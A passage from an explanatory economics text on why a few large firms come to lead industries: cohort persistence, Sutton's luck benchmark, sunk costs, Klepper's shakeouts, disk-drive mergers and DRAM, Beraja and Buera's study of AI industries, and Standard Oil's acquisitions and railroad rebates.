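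The second ingredient is a technology that uses more machinery and works better at large scale, which entrants can adopt from 1860 by paying a large one-off cost. Doubling a firm's workforce raises output by 56 percent with the old technology and by about 68 percent with the new one, after subtracting the cost of the extra machines. The one-off cost starts at 27,000 units of labour, which is too much for anyone, and falls to 8,000 by 1899, while the median firm employs about nine units. Only around one entrant in a thousand is good enough to make the investment worthwhile. Existing firms cannot switch, because in this account the technology needs a kind of organization that is hard to build inside an old company.

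The early adopters therefore outgrow all older firms. Their lead over later adopters comes from learning, which raises a firm's productivity by only 0.3 percent a year, or about 16 percent over fifty years. When Ma and colleagues set learning to zero, the companies from around 1900 were still noticeable in 2018 but were no longer the largest group. Throughout, luck keeps changing how individual firms rank.

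They also tested two other explanations. One was the fast growth of American manufacturing until about 1970, which might have produced unusually many new firms. But in a model based on that growth, the largest cohort among the top firms of 2018 comes from the 1960s, not from around 1900. The other was rising entry costs, for instance from regulation. These would protect every incumbent, including companies founded long before the 1880s. The model removes those older companies from the top only if there is so much turmoil that almost no firm stays there from 1955 to 2018.

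The researchers chose the model's settings to reproduce the generation's share of top firms, so matching that share is only weak evidence for the model. The model also gives about the right overlap between the 1955 and 2018 lists, which is stronger evidence because they didn't choose the settings to match it. They calculate that the generation would still be visible 250 years after the technology arrived. Nobody can check that figure, and it assumes no second revolution of the same kind. Still, the model shows that a cohort can dominate for a very long time even if none of its members has any power over price.

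Retail and wholesale trade had no dominant generation of companies. The median age of the fifty largest rose only from 62 in 1956 to 75 in 2018, as each wave of grocery chains and department stores gave way to another. When Ma and colleagues fitted their model to trade, they estimated a learning rate of practically zero. They suggest that improvements are hard to spread across hundreds of shops, or that rivals can easily copy them. Yet retailers survived at almost the same rate as manufacturers, 18 percent against 21, so knowing that a sector has a dominant generation helps very little in predicting whether a given company in it will survive.

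Large service companies are mostly too young to classify. Their founding dates cluster between 1960 and 1980, and their median age in 2018 was 43. They may turn out to be another special generation, but Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to tell.

Germany's largest industrials follow the American pattern, with a cohort from around 1900 that still leads. This makes American regulation an unlikely cause, since Germany had different laws. In Britain, the leading industrials of 2018 were fairly young, and no cohort stands out. This counts against the world wars as the cause, since Britain fought in them too. Ma and colleagues prefer the business historian Alfred Chandler's explanation that British family firms were slow to invest in large plants and professional management. In their model, the cluster around 1900 doesn't form if the new technology's cost falls over a century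 instead of forty years.

Hannah's figures fit badly with Chandler's explanation. If poor management had held large British companies back, they should have done worst. Yet 47 percent of the 15 British giants of 1912 were still in the world's top hundred in 1995, compared with 29 percent of the German giants and 17 percent of the American ones. The two sets of data don't contradict each other, because a few British giants could have lasted while newcomers filled most of the other places in the national top 200. But 15 companies are too few to establish much about British management either way.

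### How long is a long time?

A company can stay on a national list by moving into another business, as American Can did when it went into financial services. It can also drop off while still leading its own small market. Market shares are a better guide to whether rivals can displace a leader, but economists can disagree about whether twenty years in the lead is a long time. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, argues that this judgment needs a benchmark, and proposes the time a leader would last by luck alone.

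In the benchmark, a narrowing gap between the leader and its rival has no tendency to narrow further or to widen again. Each year's change is simply a random draw. To make predictions, Sutton needs to know how large the draws are, and here the data show a convenient regularity. If m is a firm's market share in percent,

standard deviation of the yearly change in m = c × √m

where c measures how volatile the industry is. A firm with four times the share has about four times as many products, each of which gains or loses customers at random. The variances add up, so the total variance is four times as large and the standard deviation twice as large. It follows that the square root of a firm's share moves by steps of about the same typical size, c/2, whether the firm is large or small. The distance between √m for the leader and √m for the rival then follows a random walk, and standard formulas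 give the chance that it reaches zero by a certain date.

Suppose the leader has 36 percent of a market and its rival 25 percent, so the square roots are 6 and 5 and the distance is 1. If c is 0.4, the leader's share typically moves by 2.4 percentage points a year and the rival's by 2, and the distance changes by about 0.28. The rival then has about a 45 percent chance of overtaking the leader at some point in the next 22 years, so a leader with no advantage except its head start is more likely than not to stay ahead of this rival for the whole period. Most people would guess a much shorter time, and might credit a barrier or a brilliant manager for a lead that the head start is enough to explain.

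Sutton applied the benchmark to 45 narrow Japanese industries, from margarine to motorcycles, using data from 1974 to 1999. Mergers between leading firms were rare, so they hardly affect the count. Over one 15-year period, the second-largest firm overtook the leader in 11 industries, while the benchmark predicted 14.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Sutton repeated the count from other starting years, and each time the number of overtakings tended to be lower than predicted, significantly so for two of the four starting years.

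Another test needs no estimate of volatility. If the gap between two firms followed a pure random walk, then once they had drawn level, they would have an even chance of crossing again in the second half of the remaining period. Eighteen industries allowed this test, so about nine should have had such a crossing. Only five did, and luck would produce five or fewer about 5 percent of the time. Leaders therefore seem to last somewhat longer than luck explains, though the published version, Sutton (2007), limits this conclusion to "at least some industries".

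The benchmark probably misses some entrenchment, because it takes the volatility of each industry's market shares as given. In the four most concentrated industries, no rival overtook the leader, and the benchmark predicted almost no overtaking because the leaders were far ahead and shares hardly moved. But shares may have been stable because the leaders had locked in their customers. A record that matches the benchmark shows only that the leader did not pull away again whenever a rival came close.

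Sutton also looked at individual industries and found no common mechanism. Japanese margarine makers kept launching new varieties, but rivals copied them at once and market shares stayed stable. As cash registers changed from electromechanical machines to computer networks, one firm after another took the lead. In beer, years of competition over novel bottles and cans did not shift market shares. Then, in the 1980s, Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and it rose to second place. Sutton doubts that anyone could have predicted from the industry's characteristics which campaign would work.

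### Has leadership become safer?

Consumer brands offer a longer record of leadership in individual markets. *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) identified the leading brand in 125 product categories at seven dates from 1921 to 2010. Half of the leading brands lost the lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product. Leaders lasted longest in food and household supplies and shortest in clothing and durable goods. The Tuck School of Business' article on the research, *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, reports that 95 percent of leaders keep their position from one year to the next. If that rate stayed constant, half would still lose the lead within about 13.5 years.

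According to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, the researchers dropped product types that had declined sharply, such as typewriters and fountain pens. This excludes the competition Schumpeter considered most dangerous, in which a new product destroys the leader's whole market. The true turnover among leading brands was therefore probably higher than the researchers measured.

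Golder and colleagues also found that leaders have kept their positions much less often in recent decades than in earlier ones, which agrees with the rising turbulence Louçã and Mendonça saw among manufacturers. By contrast, Bennett (2020) reports in *Changes in persistence of performance over time* that firms in the top ranks have become steadily more likely since the 1980s to be there again the following year. But the correlation between a firm's performance in one year and the next peaked in the mid-1980s and had fallen by the end of the study.

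Both of Bennett's results can hold if the top firms have moved further ahead. Suppose the top firm earns a return of 12 percent and the next firm earns 10 percent. If the top firm's return drops to 9 percent, it loses its rank. If it had started at 30 percent, it could fall to 20 percent and still be first, so its performance could become less predictable while its rank became more secure. Bennett writes in a summary for managers that the increase in churn is among lower-ranked firms, and that neither weaker antitrust enforcement nor globalization fits the timing of the changes.

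This result may differ from the brand study's because the two studies count different things. A large company can lose the lead in one product category and still have many others. Golder and colleagues also added nearly fifty categories of newer technology products, where leads may be shorter. Exceptional profits seldom last. *Sustained competitive advantage*, a study of 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years, found that very few firms achieved superior performance and that they very rarely kept it for long. Wibbens (2021), in *Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources*, estimates that the average competitive advantage lasts longer, about 18 years, using a model that includes skills such as planning and buying other companies well.

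### One firm or a small group

The same half-life can look reassuring to someone worried about one company, but worrying to someone concerned about a group of leading firms. Suppose five firms lead an industry and each has a 50 percent chance of still being a leader in 28 years, independently of the others. The chance that all five remain is about 3 percent, but the chance that at least one remains is about 97 percent, so a newcomer would very likely still face one of the old leaders.

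A group of leading firms can also stay closed to outsiders while its members trade the lead. In Japanese photocopiers, an innovative follower caught up with the market leader, and the two then shared first place for 15 years. Counting lost leads would make this market look competitive, although customers still had the same two main suppliers. The brand data are mixed on how common this is. When the lead changed between two of the seven dates, a former leader rarely took it; one did so in only 4 percent of all the intervals studied. In quarterly data from 2003 to 2008, however, strategy+business reports that 1,004 brands regained the lead within three quarters of losing it. Close rivals therefore often trade the lead over short periods, but over many years the new leader is usually a brand that had not led before.

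The generation of 1880 to 1920 is a much looser group. Its members include brewers, carmakers and chemical firms that mostly never competed with one another, and new members kept rising from far down the ranks. Its long dominance resembles a shakeout across all of manufacturing. In a shakeout, most makers of a new product disappear while output grows. The generation's dominance suggests that companies founded later were at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a few firms controlled who could succeed.

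### Turnover across countries

Large companies are less stable in some countries than in others, and *Big business stability and economic growth* (Fogel, Morck and Yeung, 2008) used these differences to study how turnover affects growth. It listed the ten largest employers in each of 44 countries in 1975, counting a family's or a government's linked companies as one business, and followed them up in 1996. A business counted as dead if it had less than a tenth of its 1975 workforce. Countries where more of the old leaders had died grew faster in the 1990s, allowing for their initial income, education and capital. An earlier version of the paper found that the disappearance of old leaders mattered more for this result than the rise of new ones.

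Fast growth might cause turnover by lifting new firms past the old ones. That would explain why old leaders lose their rank, but less easily why they collapse. Growth at the start of the period was also unrelated to how stable the leaders were, which loosely suggests that the turnover came first. An attempt to establish the direction of cause statistically failed because the available variables were too weak.

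Turnover was higher in countries that were more open to the world economy, had stronger shareholder rights, relied less on banks and had smaller governments. The link with openness is the opposite of what one would expect if competition by itself entrenched large firms. But open economies differ from closed ones in many other ways, and a national champion that collapses under foreign competition may have lost to a company that is just as entrenched in its own country.

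## How competition itself can leave a few large firms

Competition may not protect particular companies, but it can still leave an industry with only a few large firms. Economists have described several ways this can happen without collusion, mergers or government favors. One explanation starts from fixed costs, another from customers who switch easily to a cheaper seller, and a third from research that is more profitable for companies that are already large.

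### Fixed costs and tough pricing

Sutton, who proposed luck as the benchmark for lasting leadership, is better known for a theory of how many firms a market can support. The theory starts with a sunk cost, which a firm must pay to enter and can't recover if it leaves, such as the cost of a plant that can make only one product. F is this cost, and S is the total amount buyers spend on the product. In the Cournot model, the standard model of firms that compete on quantity, each firm decides how much to make, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything the firms produce.

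An extra unit brings in the price P, but it also slightly lowers the price of every other unit the firm sells. With N identical firms and fixed total spending, that loss comes to P/N. Each firm therefore expands until

P − P/N = marginal cost

This means that gross profit, before the entry cost, is 1/N of revenue. Each firm's revenue is S/N, so its gross profit is S/N². New firms keep entering as long as this covers F, which gives

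N = √(S / F)

If buyers spend 100 and the entry cost F is 1, the market supports ten firms, which charge about 11 percent more than marginal cost. If F is 25, the market supports two firms, which charge twice marginal cost. Each of the two earns a gross profit of 25, just enough to cover the cost of entry.

The number of firms a market supports also depends on how hard they compete on price. Suppose buyers will pay at most twice the marginal cost. If the sellers secretly agree to charge that maximum, half of all revenue is gross profit, however many sellers there are. If they undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, a second firm can never recover its entry cost, as with the second table-tennis factory in Goldstein and Salib's argument. The table shows how many firms the market supports when buyers spend 100.

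| How firms set prices | Entry cost of 1 | Entry cost of 4 | Entry cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agreement on the maximum price | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| Quantity-setting | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Undercutting down to marginal cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When firms compete harder on price, the market supports fewer of them, because each needs a larger share of sales to cover the cost of entry. The HHI can therefore badly misrepresent how hard firms compete. With an entry cost of 1, the fifty firms in the secret agreement have an HHI of only 200 but charge twice the marginal cost, while the ten quantity-setting firms have an HHI of 1,000 and charge much less. In the bottom row, the only firm can charge the maximum price.

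### Spending that grows with the market

Industries in large economies are often concentrated, even though the quantity-setting formula predicts that a market with four times the sales supports twice as many firms. Sutton's explanation is that firms in many industries choose how much to spend on research or advertising to outdo each other, and the amount worth spending rises with the size of the market. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost.

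To see what changes, suppose that each firm can improve its product, and that a 1 percent improvement requires β percent more research. A better product wins customers from the other firms. In the quantity-setting model, a firm that improves its product by 1 percent while its rivals stand still gains gross profit of

0.02 × S × (N − 1)² / N³

Firms raise their research spending until this gain equals the cost of the improvement, which is β percent of F. Free entry still requires that F equal S/N². Putting the two conditions together gives

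(N − 1)² / N = β / 2

The number of firms no longer depends on market size. If β is 4.5, the market supports four firms whether buyers spend 100 or 10,000. Each firm spends 6.25 on research in the small market and 625 in the large one. A gain in market share is worth a hundred times as much in the large market, so the firms spend a hundred times as much trying to get it, and a fifth firm could not cover its costs.

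In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. For products that firms hardly advertise, such as salt and sugar, larger national markets could be much less concentrated than small ones. For heavily advertised products, such as breakfast cereals, even the largest markets stayed fairly concentrated. The theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, and mergers or luck can push the actual level higher. It also assumes that a better product attracts customers from every rival, which isn't true when each firm serves a separate niche.

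### Customers who move to the cheaper firm

Firms can also become unequal without any change in their sunk costs. Suppose that two firms make similar goods, one at a marginal cost of 1.0 and the other at 1.2. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between them: if one good becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, buyers take about σ percent more of it relative to the other. A simple version of the model gives both firms the same markup, σ / (σ − 1), and

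cheaper firm's revenue / costlier firm's revenue = (1.2 / 1.0)^(σ − 1)

Now suppose buyers become more sensitive to price, perhaps because a website lets them compare offers, so σ rises from 3 to 11. Neither firm's costs change.

| | σ = 3 | σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Markup of both firms | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Prices | 1.50 and 1.80 | 1.10 and 1.32 |
| Cheaper firm's share of revenue | 59 percent | 86 percent |
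| HHI | about 5,200 | about 7,600 |
| Gross profits if buyers spend 100 | 19.7 and 13.7 | 7.8 and 1.3 |

Competition has become tougher by any ordinary standard. Customers pay about a quarter less, and both firms earn less than before. Yet the leader's market share and the HHI have both jumped.

The low markup depends on the second firm staying in business. If each firm has fixed costs of 5, both can cover them when σ is 3, but only the lower-cost firm can when σ is 11. Once the other closes, nothing keeps the survivor's markup at 1.1. Even before that, a firm with 86 percent of sales would probably notice that it could raise its price without losing many customers. The model rules this out by assuming a constant markup.

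Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, looked for this kind of shift in American census data from 1982 to 2012. Concentration rose on average in all six sectors they studied, and workers' share of income fell most in the industries that concentrated most. Most of that fall came from sales moving to companies that already spent little of their revenue on wages, while the typical company's wage share changed much less. Industries with faster growth in patenting or productivity also concentrated more, which is easier to explain if better firms were winning sales than if barriers were protecting complacent incumbents from competition.

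These data don't show that buyers became more sensitive to price. The best firms may have pulled further ahead on cost, for instance by making better use of software, which would also have shifted sales toward them. Competition may also explain concentration better in some decades than in others, since a firm can win its position by being cheaper and later keep it by other means. In *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2020) found signs of efficient concentration in the 1990s, but linked concentration after 2000 to higher prices, weaker investment and rising barriers to entry.

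### Why research pays more for a larger firm

In the two-firm example, one company happens to have lower costs. Steven Klepper, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how firms of equal ability could drift apart. His model, in the form that Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, applied to carmakers, gives each firm a yearly profit of

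(price − common cost + saving from research) × output − research spending − cost of growing

Research that lowers the cost of each unit is worth more to a firm that makes more units, but it costs the same however many the firm makes. Suppose the saving per unit grows with the square root of research spending, so that quadrupling the spending only doubles the saving. A firm that makes 1,000 units might then do best by spending $500, which saves it $1 a unit. An equally able firm that makes 10,000 units would do best by spending $50,000, which saves it $10 a unit. After paying for the research, the small firm gains 50 cents a unit and the large one gains $5.

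The large firm therefore has a better margin and more reason to expand. As large firms grow, they push the price down. If the price falls to $1 below the unit cost of a company that does no research, the small firm loses 50 cents per unit and closes, while the large one still makes $4 per unit.

Time of entry matters because hiring, building and finding customers all cost more when a firm rushes them, so firms take years to grow large. If two firms are equally good at research, the one that entered earlier is always larger. Eventually the price is so low that even the most able newcomer would lose money, so entry stops. After that, the established firms keep growing, and the latest and least able entrants leave first.

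In the model, every firm can copy each improvement for free one period later, and every firm takes the market price as given. Free copying doesn't save the small firms, because by the time they have copied one improvement, the large firms have made another.

### Four shakeouts

Klepper and several colleagues listed every company that had entered certain American industries, four of which had especially severe shakeouts. The table combines figures on automobiles from Klepper's study, on tires from Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, on televisions from Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, and on penicillin from Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi's *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (2014).

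| Industry | Entry | Peak number of producers | Later number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 82 firms in 1907, only 15 from 1923 to 1966 | 272 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 |
| Tires | 42 a year from 1917 to 1922, two a year from 1926 to 1950 | 278 in 1922 | 49 in 1950 |
| Televisions | 156 from 1946 to 1957, almost none from 1958 to 1989 | 105 around 1950 | 21 |
| Penicillin | Net gain of 9 firms from 1946 to 1952 | 30 in 1952 | about 9 in the early 1980s |

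A few of the surviving car and tire companies held most of their markets. After 1930, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80 percent of American cars. The four largest tire companies had 79 percent of the tire market in 1931.

Counts of producers vary a lot by source. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) uses an almanac that shows a peak of only about 55 carmakers, because it leaves out many small ones. Hünermund and colleagues plot counts that never go much above 90 for either cars or televisions. All the sources show a steep fall after the peak, so they disagree mostly about how many tiny companies came and went.

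Shrinking demand can't explain most of this. Tire output grew strongly until 1929, by which time more than half of the 278 makers had left the industry. Penicillin output kept rising until the mid-1970s, more than twenty years after the number of makers had peaked. Mergers don't explain most of it either. About 6 percent of the carmakers left by merging with or selling to another, and acquisitions account for only 3 percent of the exits from penicillin after the number of makers peaked. But General Motors began as a merger, so mergers mattered more among the largest carmakers than among the hundreds that closed.

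The American government sponsored the early research on penicillin during the Second World War, and any company could license the results without paying royalties. Companies that entered in 1946 therefore had access to much the same basic technology as the incumbents, but the survivors were still mostly the largest and earliest producers. Customers benefited greatly in the meantime, as the average price of a billion units fell from $22,580 in 1946 to $520 in 1956, in 1982 dollars.

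Early entrants were much more likely to become leaders. In tires, 11 of the 105 firms that entered from 1901 to 1911 became leading producers, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered from 1912 to 1925. In televisions, the figures were 7 of 72 for the first three years and 1 of 84 for the next nine. But a leader could still enter years after its industry began. The American car industry began in 1895, and Ford entered in 1903. Of the 725 companies that ever entered the industry, 145 were spinoffs, started by people who had worked for or founded another carmaker. Spinoffs and firms with experience in related trades generally outlived other firms that entered at the same time.

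### One invention or a growing lead

A single invention might also cause a shakeout. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, traced the tire industry's shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine for mixing rubber with chemicals. In their account, the new technology greatly increased the best size for a producer, and companies that failed to adopt it had to leave the industry.

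Buenstorf and Klepper point to a different invention, the cord tire, which lasted longer than the older fabric tire. In 1917 only ten firms made cord tires, which accounted for 10 percent of tire sales. Their share rose to almost half by 1922, and by 1925 nearly all tires were cord tires. The change first attracted new firms, with 249 entering between 1917 and 1922, but more than half lasted less than five years. The new design helped outsiders enter, but it also gave companies more to improve, and the big established producers could spread the cost of improvements over the most tires.

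The mixer is a less convincing cause, because an outside supplier sold it in different sizes to anyone who wanted one, and it affected only one of five production stages of similar cost. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared all four industries and concluded that the growing lead of some early entrants, rather than any particular invention or standard design, had caused the shakeouts.

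The carmakers' survival records support this view. Klepper found that firms that entered before 1905, from 1905 to 1909, and from 1910 on disappeared at about the same rate until they were roughly seven years old. After that, the earliest group survived best and the latest worst. This is almost the reverse of what we would expect if one event had caused the exits, since early entrants would then have had their advantage while young and lost it once the event had passed.

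Luck can also produce this pattern of entry and exit, so the pattern alone can't show what caused it. In the model that Hünermund and colleagues fitted to penicillin, firms don't choose how much research to do. Each has a small chance in every period of discovering an efficient process, and once a few have succeeded, the rest gradually leave the industry. The model fits the data only if the unlucky firms' marginal costs are about 45 times those of the lucky ones, which is hard to take literally. Klepper's account explains more, including which firms survive, but it fits best in industries where a cost saving applies to everything a company sells.

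### Lasers, where the shakeout came late

The laser industry had no shakeout from 1961 until the mid-1990s. Output grew during that time, and so did the number of American producers. A theory in which research always favors the largest firm would not predict this, since lasers are as research-intensive as televisions.

One explanation, from Klepper and Thompson's *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (2003), is that an industry can consist of many submarkets, each with its own customers and technology. Firms grow by entering new submarkets and shrink when old ones disappear. A laser that cuts sheet metal, for example, is of no use in a barcode scanner. A company that improved one kind of laser could not spread the cost of that work over the others, so being the largest laser maker brought little advantage in research.

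Around 1988 a better way of powering solid-state lasers changed that. These lasers became cheaper and could produce many more wavelengths, so they began to compete with several other kinds. Previously separate niches now overlapped, as Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper (2014) describe in *Latent submarket dynamics and industry evolution*. The number of laser producers peaked at 172 in 1996 and fell to 87 by 2007, while total output continued to grow.

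This is good evidence for the research explanation, because the shakeout began when the explanation's main condition was met. A practical test for other industries is whether an improvement made for one group of customers helps a company win the rest. If it does, a large company can justify research that a specialist can't afford. Otherwise, an industry can spend heavily on research and still have room for many firms.

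### Practice that fades

Companies also lower their costs through experience, as workers and managers find faster methods the more they produce. Economists call this learning by doing. By itself, it should not protect a leader for long, because the savings usually shrink as experience accumulates. A follower should therefore catch up once the leader has little left to learn.

Kellogg Insight's *Remaining the Market Leader* (2011) describes a model by David Besanko and three other economists in which the follower often doesn't catch up, because companies lose know-how as well as gain it. Skilled people leave, and methods fall out of use when production slows. Suppose a firm has to sell 100 units a month to keep the skill it has. If the leader sells 150 and the follower 50, the leader's costs fall and the follower's rise, even if they were once equally skilled.

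In the model, forgetting can strengthen the leader, even though the leader has more to forget. Each sale it wins adds to its own experience and leaves the follower with less practice, so the leader has two reasons to cut its price. If the follower comes close, the leader starts a price war, sometimes selling below cost. A follower that expects this may accept second place, and then both firms can charge higher prices. Prices are therefore lowest while the firms are still competing for the lead.

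This can happen even if the leader doesn't have lower costs, as long as the follower expects intense competition. But the model shows only that this outcome is possible. Kellogg Insight gives the example of Intel's long lead over AMD in microchips, which has become a weaker example since 2011 as AMD has gained ground.

### Disk drives and memory chips

The hard disk drive industry combines most of these forces. Igami and Uetake (2016), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, follow the industry from 1996 to 2015, as it shrank from a dozen producers worldwide to three. Buyers saw little difference between brands, so price competition was fierce. The amount of data a disk could hold doubled about every twelve months, and factory equipment became obsolete within a few quarters, so producers had to keep buying new equipment just to stay in the market. Drives are also cheap to ship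 relative to their value, which Sutton gave as one reason such industries become concentrated worldwide.

Mergers also reduced the number of drive makers. *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports that the later published version of Igami and Uetake's study counts six mergers, five exits and one entry. The founder of one former drive maker told Igami and Uetake that companies merged mostly to kill competitors, because "it's cheaper to buy them than to compete with them". Tough pricing and constant reinvestment made it hard for a dozen firms to survive, but the remaining companies could buy rivals instead of having to beat them. Stricter merger control might have left more than three firms, or the weaker ones might have gone bankrupt instead.

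Igami and Uetake used their model to estimate when regulators should have stepped in. Blocking mergers keeps more competitors in the market later, but it also lowers the price an owner can expect from selling a struggling company, which discourages firms from entering or investing. They found that the best fixed rule was to block mergers once five or fewer firms were left. The regulators' actual limit of about three was not drastically worse, but allowing the industry to shrink to two firms or one would have been far more harmful. The incentive to innovate increased steeply as the number of firms rose from one to three, then mostly levelled off.

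The last three mergers, in 2011 and 2012, reduced the industry from five firms to three. Bennato and colleagues studied how they affected innovation. Research spending rose and patenting fell, perhaps because the merged companies no longer duplicated each other's work or patented defensively. Seagate and Toshiba brought out more new models, while Western Digital brought out fewer. Regulators had made Western Digital keep the business it bought from Hitachi separate for years, which may explain the difference. Because these companies sold worldwide, the mergers affected every comparable market, and the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. The results fit the view that three firms can be enough to keep innovation going, at least for a few years.

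Memory chips are a similar case. Each generation of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, requires very expensive new factories, and one maker's chips can usually replace another's. In bad years, prices have fallen too low for weaker producers to pay for those factories. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now make most of the world's DRAM.

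In 2026 these survivors could charge much more than in the lean years, because AI data centers needed more memory than the factories could make. If factories can produce 100 units and buyers want 120 at the old price, the price rises until some buyers give up, whether three companies own the factories or fifty. So the high prices alone don't show that the makers were restricting supply. Concentration has more effect on whether companies build new factories. When there are fifty owners, each has reason to build, because the resulting fall in price will mostly hurt the others. An owner with only two rivals has less reason, since a new factory will lower the price of a large part of its own output. A new company is unlikely to end the shortage quickly, because it would need years to build a plant and learn to run it.

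### Should governments wait?

Beraja and Buera argue that in some industries where competition tends to produce a few large firms, a government can wait until this has happened before deciding whether to act. In their model, a new technology attracts many small firms with high costs. Each has a constant chance of making an innovation that turns it into a large firm with low costs. As more firms become large, the small ones have less reason to stay, and eventually only large firms remain.

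How the industry gets there depends on the gap in costs between small and large firms. If there is no gap, the number of firms hardly changes, and they compete in the market from the start. If the gap is very wide, small firms sell almost nothing and compete for the market instead, each staying only because it might become large. None leaves until the last profitable place for a large firm is taken, and then all the remaining small firms leave at once. In a numerical example, the industry behaves in this second way even when small firms have only twice the marginal cost of large ones.

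The government in the model can't set prices, but it can subsidize small firms. Suppose two large firms would remain without subsidies, and three would be better for society. When the cost gap is wide, the government can wait until two large firms have emerged and then subsidize small firms until a third appears. Earlier subsidies would be wasted, because the hope of winning already attracts enough entrants. Officials also learn more about costs and demand by waiting. When the gap is narrower, small firms care more about their current sales, and subsidies have to start earlier.

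An industry with only large firms may also need no government intervention. More firms mean lower prices but also more duplicated fixed costs, and the number that survive can happen to roughly balance the two. If the large firms collude, however, their higher profits attract more entrants and more firms grow large, as in the top row of the first table. The government should then break up the agreement, and Beraja and Buera find that this too can wait until the industry has concentrated if the cost gap is wide.

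Beraja and Buera examined 155 American digital and AI industries, such as machine learning and consumer payments, to see which kind of industry AI resembles. Using data on venture-backed companies, they compared a large firm in each industry, at the 90th percentile of size, with a small one at the 10th. In the median industry the large firm was about 40 times as big as the small one, and in a few it was 120 times as big. When carmakers were most numerous, the ratio was 33. Beraja and Buera infer that most of these industries need early help even less than the car industry did.

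The comparison is too rough to be strong evidence. The ratio of 40 for digital firms is only slightly above the 33 for carmakers, and the first is based on employees while the second is based on cars sold. The almanac used for the carmakers omits most of the small ones. The data on digital firms group companies into five size classes, the largest running from 251 to 10,000 employees, so a company with 10,000 employees counts the same as one with 251. The model also depends on differences in cost, which differences in size reflect only indirectly.

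The advice to wait depends more on what the government can do later. Small firms enter early partly because they expect the promised support, but once they have entered, the government may prefer to pay less. If they foresee this, the government has to start paying sooner, though most of the help still comes late. The case for waiting also weakens if the first large firm can use tactics that drive small rivals out. That firm then becomes a lasting monopolist after a single innovation, unless antitrust law stops it or the government can credibly threaten to support its rivals immediately.

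Beraja and Buera also assume that a large firm never leaves the market, so their model can show how few large firms remain but not how long any company stays one of them. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler emerged from a shakeout much like the one in the model, and for the next few decades they competed mostly with each other. Whether a later challenger with a better product could have displaced them depends on what leaders can do to a capable rival, which the model mostly leaves out.

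## How leaders hold their position against able rivals

A leading company can respond to a capable rival by improving its product, but it can also sell below cost until the rival closes, buy the rival, or use its control of something the rival needs, such as freight, a telephone connection or a place on the screen of a new computer. Historians and courts have studied these tactics at Standard Oil, the Bell System, Microsoft, Google and Meta. All five companies also had good products, and their defenders thought this was enough to explain their success.

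### Standard Oil and the railroads

Around 1870, almost anyone with a little capital could start an oil refinery in the United States. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had only about 10 percent of the business, according to *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958). Refiners formed associations to keep prices up, but members kept breaking the agreements. By 1880 Standard controlled 90 to 95 percent of refining capacity, according to *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966).

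Standard Oil grew mainly by buying other companies. Government lawyers later counted 223 acquisitions, including 123 refineries. Standard dismantled at least 75 of those refineries and eventually made most of its oil in 20 plants. The dispute is about why so many owners sold.

In the popular account, which the journalist Ida Tarbell did much to spread, Standard cut its prices in one town after another until its competitors gave up. McGee argued that this would have been foolish. Suppose Standard sells 75 barrels in a town, its rivals sell 25, and every barrel costs the same to produce. If Standard lowers the price to $1 a barrel below cost, it loses $75 and the rivals together lose $25. To keep the price down, it must also serve every customer, so its losses grow as the rivals sell less. The rivals can close for a while and reopen when the price recovers. Even if they go bankrupt, someone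 else can buy their refineries and start again. Buying the rivals out at a generous price costs less and brings in monopoly profits immediately.

McGee then went through the record of the government's lawsuit, which runs to more than 13,500 pages. He found little about price cuts against refiners, and fewer than ten small oil dealers whose disappearance might have been related to local price cutting. A former employee blamed Standard's delivery wagons for ruining Cleveland's kerosene peddlers, whose number fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908. But in the same years the city went from no natural-gas meters to almost 84,000, and people with gas lamps need less kerosene.

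McGee's calculation treats each price war separately, which is its main weakness. A costly fight in one town might persuade owners in twenty other towns to sell cheaply. In *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, Dalton and Esposito (2007) re-examined the same trial record and disputed his reading, partly because his paper seems to have shaped the Supreme Court's view of predatory pricing. McGee also left out railroad rebates, which most historians now think mattered more than the price wars.

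Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, explain the railroads' rebates to Standard Oil as payment for policing their agreement on rates. New firms could enter refining easily but not railroading, so the railroads that carried oil could profit by fixing their rates, provided that none secretly undercut the others. Standard enforced the agreement by moving its own barrels to the other railroads whenever one carried more than its agreed share. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more, which pushed existing refiners to sell to Standard and discouraged new ones. Granitz and Klein conclude that Standard had no independent market power in refining, and that its power over prices vanished whenever the railroads' agreement broke down.

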